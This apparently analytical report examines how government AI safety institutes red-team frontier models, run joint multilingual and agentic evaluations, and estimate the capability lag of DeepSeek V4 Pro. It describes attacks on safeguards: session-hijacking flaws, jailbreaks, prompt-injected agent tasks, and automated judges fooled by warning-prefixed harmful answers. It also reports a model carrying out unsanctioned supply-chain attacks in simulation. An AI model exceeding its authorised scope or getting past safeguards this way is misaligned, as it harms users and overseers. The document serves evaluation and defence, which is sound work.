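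Anthropic mentions daily contact during critical phases, but it credits most of the findings to "government red-teamers" without naming the institute, and it gives no repair times. Readers therefore can't tell whether the British or the American team found more, or whether one team's discovery depended on the other's.

### Who reports each link, and what they gain

The grades in the table are rough judgements about the public evidence for the work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

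| Link | Best evidence | Who reports it | What they gain | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Named models and kinds of access | Companies and institutes | A reputation for openness; standing in government | Strong |
| Test | Joint tests in 2024, longer work in 2025 | Companies and institutes | The same | Strong |
| Finding | Two American flaws, over a dozen British reports | Mostly companies | Little, since faults are embarrassing | Fairly strong |
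| Report to company | Regular meetings, descriptions of what testers reported | Companies | A reputation for cooperation | Fairly strong |
| Repair | One-day repair, redesigned safeguards | Companies | Proof that they act on warnings | Moderate |
| Retest | Repeated British rounds in 2025 | OpenAI, giving the institute's view | Proof that the repairs worked | Moderate for the UK, none found for the US |
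| Less harm | None found | Nobody | – | None |

The companies are the main sources on the repairs, and they have reasons to describe them favorably. OpenAI, for example, wants a stronger US institute as part of a single national safety regime in which the federal government leads the testing, and a story about the institute's success supports that case. The detail about the one-day repair also makes the company look good. But a company would be unlikely to invent a story in which it admits that outsiders could take over a customer's session in a product already on sale.

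The two governments' statements support the companies' accounts of the repairs but add no details. NIST (2025) credited the American institute's work with "concrete security improvements", and both NIST and the AI Security Institute referred readers to the companies' two posts. The institutes' endorsement is still some evidence, since their staff would have known if the companies had invented the repairs. A year later OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* again credited both institutes with improvements to its systems, but it added no new evidence.

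### The evidence from 2026

The British claims grew larger in 2026 without becoming much more precise. In March Narayan, the AI minister responsible for the institute, told Parliament in a written answer that it had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies had addressed before release. The answer in Hansard includes no count. The annual report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite for their "dozens" opens with a statement by the top official at DSIT, who gives no number of vulnerabilities and no list of repairs. Narayan's is the more useful of these claims because it covers repairs as well as findings.

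An exact count might not help much. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reported 62,000 vulnerabilities from a single exercise with the security company Gray Swan, while OpenAI counted little more than a dozen British reports over a summer. The exercise presumably counted individual successful attacks, many of which exploited the same weakness, while each British report described a problem in enough detail for engineers to work on it. Adding the two figures would give a total that mostly reflected the looser way of counting.

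Measurements of how hard a safeguard is to defeat are better evidence of whether companies made repairs. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort to defeat. The institute has a stake in showing progress, but it also reported finding weaknesses in every system it tested. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from government findings, because the companies were working on their safeguards throughout.

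The most visible failure in 2026 was in retesting. In April, British testers took six hours to find a weakness in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final repair, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives a similar account. The company may well have solved the problem, but an institute that cannot check a repair has to take the company's word for the most important step.

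OpenAI said it did much of this checking itself for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It retested the model against attacks found in earlier testing periods and attacked it with its latest automated testers. If OpenAI includes government findings among these tests, they would stay useful long after the original repair. The company also considered Astra better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, the UK institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be right, because they come from different tests. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

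The AI Security Institute's best-known result of the year concerns a dangerous ability, so there was no ordinary fault to repair. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The institute had not deliberately left a way in when it designed the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

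The institute judged that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. One way for a model to qualify for that rating is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Breaking into one simulated network is consistent with that ability but does not prove it.

The published result also came too late to have caused OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra, which the company had announced by the time the model launched three months earlier. British testers had access to the model before launch and could have influenced OpenAI privately, but there is no public sign that they did. Irregular, a private tester, had seen the same rise in ability by September. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

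The December result may have done more for people outside OpenAI. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. If companies then strengthen their networks, the institute will have reduced harm without any repair to the model. An evaluator who followed only the seven-step chain would miss this benefit.

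### Would somebody else have found the same faults?

The companies had many testers besides the institutes. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, in three campaigns. Anthropic runs public bounty programmes that pay outsiders for finding faults, and its list of external testers includes METR as well as both institutes. Some of these testers would quite likely have eventually found some of the faults that the institutes found.

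The American institute found the two flaws while attacking a released product, so OpenAI's own checks had evidently not caught them before launch. Exploiting them also took skills from both ordinary computer security and AI. Anthropic made a similar point about government testers in general, that bounty programmes bring in many varied reports while specialist teams can find subtler problems. OpenAI's staff might have found the flaws later themselves, but OpenAI's account doesn't indicate whether that would have taken a week or a year.

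The length of that delay matters because an attacker could have got there first. Let f be the rate at which other friendly testers would find and repair the fault, and h the rate at which hostile people would find it. If both rates stay constant and the two groups search independently, then without the institute

chance that attackers find it first = h ÷ (h + f)

Suppose friendly testers find a fault at a rate of 0.3 a month and attackers at a rate of 0.1. The chance that attackers would have found it first is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25%. The institute's finding removed that risk, which is valuable, but much less so than if an attack had been certain. If the fault is so hard to find without inside information that the attackers' rate is only 0.01, the chance falls to about 3%.

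The second case resembles some of the British findings. OpenAI pointed out that the institute had tools, information and freedom from account bans that real attackers would lack, so it could find failures that would be much harder for malicious users to reach. Deep access therefore complicates the comparison, because it helps an institute find more faults, but attackers would probably have missed some of the extra ones. This doesn't make the British work less valuable than the American, because a biological attack could do far more damage than a hijacked browser session, and inside information can leak.

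Better private testing also reduces the institutes' contribution. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI said automated attacks by its own systems helped improve its defences. If such systems raised the friendly rate in the first example from 0.3 to 3 a month, the chance of attackers coming first would again be about 3%. The institutes are automating too. In February 2026 the British institute published a technique that generates attacks against the best-defended systems, so it is hard to say whether the companies' testing or the institutes' is improving faster.

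A fairly simple experiment would replace these guesses with data. Before a launch, the institute and the company's staff would test the same version for the same number of weeks without sharing their findings, and then compare their lists of faults. If the institute found 12 faults, the company found 40, and 9 were on both lists, the company missed 3 of the institute's 12. Those three would be the best available estimate of what government testing added during that period. Neither company's account includes this overlap. However, keeping the lists secret would delay repairs and prevent the close cooperation that both companies found so productive.

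### Findings that bind no one

Wählisch objects that the institutes can identify a danger but cannot make a company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. Companies can also mention government testing in their reports without saying what the testers found, what the company did about it, or whether the institute was satisfied. The unverified GPT-5.5 repair fits this criticism.

Companies made the repairs anyway in 2025, and completed one within a day. Not all the repairs were minor, since Anthropic restructured its safeguards when it could have patched a single hole. Companies have their own reasons to repair a fault once they know about it, including embarrassment, legal liability and the wish to keep customers. For faults like these, companies may just have needed to know about the problem, and forcing them to fix it might have added little.

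But the companies chose which examples to publish. A list of successful repairs cannot show how often a company received a finding and did nothing, and neither of the 2025 accounts describes a rejected finding or a postponed launch. Those are the cases in which the company's interests are most likely to differ from the public's. A register of every report, with the dates it was received, repaired and retested, would show whether voluntary repair works when it is expensive, and could leave out technical details. Legal powers to order repairs might change how companies respond, but measuring that change would also require such a register.

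Goodwill achieves less when testing starts late. An institute that first sees a model after launch, as happened with Mythos 5.1, can still find faults, but Ticong notes that by then it is too late for the company to change the safeguards before release.

Wählisch also worries that an institute that depends on companies for access will hesitate to criticise them. The British institute provided at least one counterexample when it published unfavourable results from its simulations of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off.

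## One model tested by several institutes: the joint exercises

Differences between institutes are easier to explain when the institutes all test the same model. The Network published three such exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They are a poor guide to which institutes test well, because the organisers wanted to compare methods and nobody knew the right answers in advance. But in one of them, three institutes found the cause of a difference between their results, which people comparing institutes from outside have rarely done.

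### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, which Meta lets anyone download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called the pilot a proof of concept. The teams wanted to learn how to test together, so they chose public tests that leading models had probably already mastered. Their experts met weekly, recorded their settings, and used the testing toolkits Inspect, from Britain, and Moonshot, from Singapore.

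All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The reading scores are F1 scores, which fall when a model leaves out parts of the right answer or adds wrong material. Only the American institute ran a third test, which covered fourteen languages, so its results can't be compared between institutes.

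| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

### A mistake and a choice

In mathematics, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. This was surprising because all three teams had put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had even used the same examples. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer and how much text the model could produce. For instance, a program that expects a bare number may mark "18 dollars" wrong, and a model that reaches its output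 limit too early is cut off before it answers. After the debugging, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

The reading scores differed because the teams had written different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered. The Americans also spent extra time improving theirs.

Singapore's 89.9% was an error because it did not measure how many problems the model could solve, which is what the team wanted to know. Nobody had a similar reason to withdraw a reading score. The British 73.3 is a reasonable estimate of how the model performs for someone who types a simple request, while the American 82.7 is closer to what it can do for someone who puts more effort into the request. An official worried about misuse would want the higher figure, while a company choosing a model for its staff might prefer the lower one.

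Whether a test setting is a mistake or a choice depends on the tester's purpose. A tight length limit makes sense in a test of whether a model can answer briefly. Testers therefore need to state their purpose before they see the score, or they can always describe a mistake as a choice.

Neither gap shows which institute is more skilled. A couple of faulty settings, which the teams found within weeks, are weak evidence about any team's competence, and the corrected Singaporean score was higher than the British one. The American institute scored higher in reading because it worked more on the prompt, and a higher score is not necessarily more accurate.

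A small puzzle remains in the mathematics results. The British score is still 1.6 points below the American, or about 21 of the test's 1,319 questions. The Network published margins of ±0.6 for the British score and ±0.5 for the American, which match one standard error for a test of that length. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.8

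The gap is twice that, which is borderline. But these margins mostly reflect luck in which questions the test contains, and much of that luck cancels out because both teams used the same questions. Some difference in method probably remained. The British team appears to have used different worked examples, which might be enough to explain the gap.

### Why the debugging worked

The correction of Singapore's score is a small but genuine causal explanation. The original gap between the American and Singaporean scores splits in the same way as the gap between the two invented institutes with unequal budgets:

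96.4 − 89.9 = (96.4 − 96.2) + (96.2 − 89.9)

The second bracket, 6.3 points, is the effect of the settings, and the first, 0.2 points, is the difference that remained after the teams dealt with them. The middle number is what Singapore would have scored with different settings, and the team could measure it by changing them. Nobody could observe the middle number in the budget example, because it was what one institute would have published with the other's budget.

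This was possible partly because everyone had the same model. A downloaded model stays the same between runs, whereas a company can alter one it hosts online. The shared logs also showed where answers were going wrong. Without them, the teams would have had to guess among many possible causes, including hardware, model version and prompt wording. Once they suspected a setting, they could change it and see how the score changed. Someone asking why the American institute stopped publishing has none of these advantages. Nobody can rerun 2026 under a different administration, and the messages that would serve as logs are mostly secret.

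This explanation is incomplete because the Network did not report how much of the 6.3 points came from reading the answers and how much from the length limit, although changing one setting at a time would have shown it. The Network also did not explain why the Singaporean team began with those settings. Inexperience, a toolkit's defaults and lack of time would each suggest something different about the institute, and the scores are consistent with all three.

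The reading scores allow a rougher analysis. The only reported difference between the British and Singaporean prompts is Singapore's four examples, which suggests that the examples raised the score by about 4 points. The Americans changed both the instructions and the reasoning, so it is impossible to tell how much of their 9.4-point lead over the British came from each.

### Ten languages and one tester

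Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, whose first results appeared at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards worked equally well in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) contains the full results.

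This exercise compared languages and graders more than institutes, because Singapore ran the main tests in every language. It tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another language model graded each answer, and then people at the institutes graded the answers in languages they knew. On average, the human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

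The graders changed with the language, so low scores for Korean answers could mean that the model is less safe in Korean or that the Korean graders are stricter. In one case, both the English and the French answers described ways to disable copyright protection. The English grader thought the answer too vague to act on, and the French grader disagreed. Vij and colleagues attributed over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which leaves up to a fifth that may be due to the graders.

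The automated judge was a bigger problem. It disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including Telugu (15.0%) and Japanese (18.9%). In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

In the Japanese results, human graders found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable. The judge flagged 41 of those and no others. An institute relying on the judge would have reported that about 90% of the answers were acceptable, while one using human graders would have reported about 80%, and a reader might conclude that they had tested different models. The true disagreement may have been larger, since the Japanese team noted that the human graders could see the judge's verdicts and might not have been fully independent.

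Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. This part most resembled the pilot, but the report's main findings include no comparison of those runs with Singapore's.

The UK led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. The members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used Inspect to analyse the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved time that had gone into reconciling methods in the pilot. However, agreeing in advance makes the testers harder to compare, because it removes the differences that would show how each institute works on its own. Singapore's mistake was discovered only because three teams had set up the same test separately.

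### Agents, and an accidental comparison of graders

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The American institute, which had helped lead the pilot, is not on the list, although the testers used its version of one of the hacking tests. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

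Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but exposed the agent to a hidden malicious instruction. In a third group, the agent could do harm by being careless. For example, one file of tweets to post contained a password. An agent passed a harmful task by refusing it and a harmless one by completing it safely. Model A, the larger of the two agents, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%.

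These rates depend on ability as well as safety. An agent may fail a harmless task because it can't use its tools, or pass a safety test because it isn't capable enough to follow the malicious instruction. The Canadian team suspected that the agents sometimes resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English because they were less capable in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

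Having learned from the earlier exercise, the organisers used two automated judges and kept their verdicts off the human graders' main sheet. The judges disagreed with the human graders more often than before, on about 23% of tasks for one and 28% for the other, and were usually more lenient. Agents' actions are probably harder to grade than conversation, though the models and tasks had also changed. UK AISI concluded that such judges could not yet reliably replace people.

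The report also contains an apparently unplanned comparison of graders. Several national teams quoted English results for the same agents to compare with results in their own languages. Model A's overall English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian team's section, 59.5% in the Korean team's and 60% in the French team's. The reported results come from a single run by Singapore, so the difference must come from the grading or the arithmetic. Some teams may simply have left out a few tasks that nobody could assess. For example, 89 passes would be 57.1% of 156 tasks but 59.7% of 149.

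Model B's results on 25 harmless English tasks show a larger discrepancy. Its pass rate is 28% (seven passes) in the Japanese section and 12% (three passes) in the Australian section. (The Japanese section includes a warning that its model labels may differ from the main report's, but its other English figures match closely.) Both teams had checked Singapore's English grades, and they may have revised them differently. Apparently, experienced teams could reach quite different results from the same output, at least on a small set of tasks.

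In the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two models, here called E and F, starting from the same settings and changing one at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), added almost no successes. In the pilot, by contrast, a limit on length had helped to produce the largest error. Testers evidently cannot assume that the settings that matter in one test will matter in another.

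Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did affect the results. In the detailed results, Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F was largely unaffected. The report's closing list of findings and UK AISI's summary both reverse the two models. The labels were probably swapped by accident, since the detailed results include a 39% fall in Model E's average score on one benchmark. Outsiders can catch an error like this only when an institute publishes its full results.

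Comparing institutes' results does not reveal errors they all share. The instructions for one hacking task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every institute using that task would have the same problem, so their scores could agree closely and all be too low.

### What the Network asks of testers

The Network's guidance of July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, addresses many of these problems. It was published under the initials of the Network's new name, NAAIMES, and is meant for outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It tells them to score every model in the same way, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the best a model can do. The pilot's reading scores showed the need for this distinction.

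According to the document, one of the most common and consequential mistakes is to improve a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score. The prompt can become fitted to those questions, and the score then overstates what the model can do on new ones. As a starting point, the document recommends using two to five questions for first experiments, then 70–80% of the rest for improving the prompt and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the final-score questions until they have finished changing the prompt.

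Testers should also keep the full logs, including the automated judge's, and record the exact model version, code and settings. They should check a sample of the judge's grades against human ones, run each question several times and report the uncertainty. Early on, they should compare their results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. Singapore's team might have noticed its mathematics error this way without help from the other institutes.

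The glossary describes preregistration as best practice. Testers write down their planned experiments and have them reviewed and approved before they start work on the model. The pilot's report already suggested this in 2024. Preregistration would make it much easier to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice, because a record would show what the tester intended.

The guidance does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do harm, so it leaves out much of the UK institute's best-known work. AISI reported that the Network's next guidance would focus particularly on agents. The current guidance also contains no recommendation for regular comparisons between testers, which other fields use to check whether a laboratory's good procedures lead to good results.

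### How laboratories compare themselves

Laboratories that analyse food, water or soil use proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends samples of the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the Proficiency Testing of Analytical Chemistry Laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) describes this as the usual format in chemistry and notes that participants generally know they are being tested. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, has run a worldwide test of this kind in which laboratories measured the elements in a river clay.

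An Australian government programme explains its calculations in Chemical Proficiency Testing's *Statistical Manual* (2019). The organiser checks that the samples are sufficiently alike, then establishes an assigned value, which is the best available estimate of the right answer, and a target standard deviation, which represents an acceptable spread of results. The usual score is

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) ÷ target standard deviation

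By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction calls for action.

The Network had set neither an assigned value nor a target standard deviation for the pilot, so nobody could say how far from the others a result had to be before it counted as poor work. Suppose, for illustration, that the assigned value for the mathematics test was 96% and the target standard deviation was 1.5 points. Singapore's first result would score −4.1, a clear failure, and its corrected result would score 0.1. With a target standard deviation of 4 points, the first result would score −1.5 and pass.

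The method does not work for the reading test. If the assigned value were the average of the three scores and the target again 1.5 points, the Americans would score 3.2 and the British −3.0, and both would need to take action though neither had made a mistake. A clay sample contains the same amount of iron however a laboratory measures it, but a model has no single reading score until someone specifies the prompt. An organiser would therefore have to fix the prompt or at least define the goal, such as finding the best score possible within a week.

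Independence is also a problem. The pilot's teams met weekly and debugged their work together, which helped them learn a great deal but made it hard to tell what each could do alone. In the later exercises, a single institute often ran the tests for everyone. The organisers also took part, whereas ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the international standard for proficiency testing, sets requirements for the organiser's impartiality and competence. Even if the tests had been independent, three testers and one round would be very little evidence.

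The Network could fix much of this fairly cheaply. An outside organiser could send every institute the same saved answers, some with planted faults, and count how many faults each institute caught. That would test graders, a major source of disagreement in the later exercises, and the planted faults would supply the missing assigned value. To test how well institutes uncover dangerous abilities, the organiser could train a small model to have a particular skill and hide it. Downloadable Chinese models, which the American and British institutes already test, would also be convenient samples, though without a known right answer.

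Secrecy would limit such a scheme. The institutes' most important work involves unreleased models that companies share with only a few testers, and tests for biological or cyber dangers that could be misused. According to AISI, Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold sensitive test questions and details of successful jailbreaks. An organiser would therefore have to use substitutes for the most dangerous material, and an institute that did well on a substitute might still do badly on the original material.

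## Two government verdicts on DeepSeek V4 Pro

The American and British institutes both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and their findings on how far it trailed the leading American models conflict less than they seem to. In May 2026 the US institute put the gap at about 8 months. In July the UK institute found that V4 Pro matched a model released 5 months before it on short hacking tasks. But V4 Pro did worse than a model 7 months older in the UK institute's long simulated attack. Results for another Chinese model suggest that the institutes agree fairly closely when they test the same subject.

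### How the US institute arrived at 8 months

Both institutes reported a capability lag, which is the time between a model's release and the earlier release of a leading model that performs about as well. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. CAISI (2026) ran it on nine benchmarks (sets of test tasks) covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

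A plain average of the nine percentages would treat a point gained on an easy benchmark as equal to a point gained on a hard one. The US institute instead used an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

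p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p ÷ (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels when we divide one model's odds by the other's:

odds for model 1 ÷ odds for model 2 = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

The method therefore assumes that a stronger model has higher odds of solving a task by the same factor on every task. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It then expressed ability in points, with every additional 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task.

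| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 749 ± 46 |

V4 Pro is 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which is 2.3 steps of 200. The odds ratio is therefore

3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

(The institute's later reports use a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which gives about 14. The difference is only rounding.)

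Odds 12.5 times higher mean a much higher success rate on hard tasks but only a slightly higher one on easy tasks, so GPT-5.5 does not necessarily solve 12.5 times as many tasks as V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58% of the time. If V4 Pro's chance is 50%, GPT-5.5's is about 93%, and if V4 Pro's is 90%, GPT-5.5's is about 99%.

To convert points into months, the US institute looked for an earlier American model at about V4 Pro's level and found GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro. The published margin of error, 28 points, is too small to matter much here. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score rose by 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month, so 28 points equal roughly two weeks of progress. But the margin doesn't cover the choice of benchmarks, which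 could matter much more.

### How the UK institute arrived at 5 months, and at more than 7

The UK institute tested only hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

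The institute then compared success rates without estimating an ability score. V4 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released exactly five months before it, on 24 November 2025.

The long test was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that a preview of Mythos completed in April. An agent has to steal data from a simulated company's protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a chain of steps that includes exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and the institute compared the average number of steps completed.

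V4 Pro got less far on this test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier. The UK institute did not regard Sonnet 4.5 as one of the leading hacking models. If better models already existed when Sonnet 4.5 came out, V4 Pro lags the leaders there by more than seven months, and it could easily be eight.

The British headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore leaves out V4 Pro's worse result. It better fits GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on the narrow tasks and one just under seven months old in the long attack.

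The UK institute gives the long attack less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, although its other networks gave broadly similar results. The institute also can't tell why a model stalls. V4 Pro may have lacked the skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a plan going for that long. Trouble keeping a plan going would also hurt it in long programming tasks, where it was well behind in the American tests.

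### Where the disagreement comes from

Five differences between the evaluations could explain the gap between the 8-month and 5-month estimates. Neither institute has broken the gap down this way.

| Difference | US institute | UK institute | What published data can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Five | Hacking only | About two months for GLM-5.2, nothing direct for V4 Pro |
| Comparison model | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Could be worth three months, unresolved |
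| Test budget | 1 million weighted tokens on hacking tasks | 2.5 million tokens per attempt; 100 million in the long attack | No visible effect within the British narrow tests |
| Effort to draw out ability | Developer's recommended settings, simple agent | No special effort for open models | One mathematics example, for GLM-5.2 |
| Aggregation | One score | Separate results | Nothing without task-by-task results |

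The best evidence on subject coverage comes from GLM-5.2, because the US institute calculated its overall ability and its hacking ability separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's overall level to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking level to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those are lags of six months overall and four in hacking. On the UK institute's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6. The two institutes therefore arrived at the same comparison model when both tested hacking, even though their tasks, budgets and statistics differed.

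The data don't justify subtracting the same two months from V4 Pro's 8-month lag. Hacking was one of V4 Pro's weaker subjects in the American tests, so a lag based on hacking alone might not have been any shorter. V4 Pro solved 32% of the American hacking tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 46%. This is at least compatible with the British finding that V4 Pro was at the level of Opus 4.5, the version before Opus 4.6.

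The choice of comparison model can change the measured lag even if nobody disagrees about ability. The research group Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Opus 4.5, released three and a half months later, scores 149.9. A model at their level is 5 months behind when compared with Opus 4.5 and over 8 months behind when compared with GPT-5. A lag is usually measured from when the leaders first reached a given level, which makes GPT-5 the right comparison. However, Epoch's index covers general ability, and Opus 4.5 may have been better at hacking. Settling this would require scores for GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on both institutes' tests.

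The budgets look further apart than they are, because the institutes may count tokens differently. The US institute counts output in full, new input at 23%, and all input, including text the agent reads again, at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 4 million, of which 500,000 are new. Its weighted total is

200,000 + (0.23 × 500,000) + (0.02 × 4,000,000) = 395,000

This illustrative run uses less than half of the American budget of 1 million. If the British limit counts every token equally, the same run would have reached it long before finishing. But AISI repeated its narrow tests with 50 million tokens per task and all 96 tasks in its collection, and every open model still matched the same closed one. The budget therefore probably doesn't explain the 5 months, though a small American budget might still have limited V4 Pro's performance.

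Neither institute tried very hard to get the best out of V4 Pro. The US institute used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own results. The UK institute made no special adjustments for open models and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. Brand and Lambert (2026) objected in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on downloadable models, that the US institute ran the models it tested in a simple command-line loop with a fixed token limit. Programmers use more elaborate tools, such as Claude Code, and AI developers train their models to work in those tools.

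The GLM-5.2 report gives some idea of how much such details can matter. With a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the model scored between 96% and 99% on the three mathematics benchmarks, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. That is a large change near the top of the scale, where a fall from 98% to 90% cuts the odds of success from 49:1 to 9:1. Nobody has published a similar comparison for V4 Pro.

### What one score hides

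V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine American benchmarks (all three in mathematics and one in science), yet finished 199 points behind it overall. On most of those four, strong and weak models alike solve nearly every task, so the results add little to an estimate of ability based on item response theory. The overall score depends much more on benchmarks that models still often fail.

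| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Brand and Lambert attributed the large gap in the US institute's results to the three benchmarks at the top of this table, and they questioned each one. The institute ran only some of the hacking challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. PortBench is private, and the puzzle scores came from a different scoring method than the public leaderboard's.

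These three benchmarks would together carry half the weight in V4 Pro's score. The institute weighted the five subjects equally, then weighted the benchmarks equally within each subject. In the published results, the hacking challenges and the puzzles are each the only benchmark in their subject, so each would carry 20%. PortBench is one of two in software engineering, so it would carry 10%. Each mathematics benchmark would carry under 7%.

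Other weights would be just as defensible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes Epoch's method, acknowledges a similar problem: splitting one benchmark into two roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. The US institute also changed its list of benchmarks within months. Its July results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract puzzles but add a new hacking benchmark, so part of the difference between V4 Pro's 8 months and GLM-5.2's 6 may come from the changed list.

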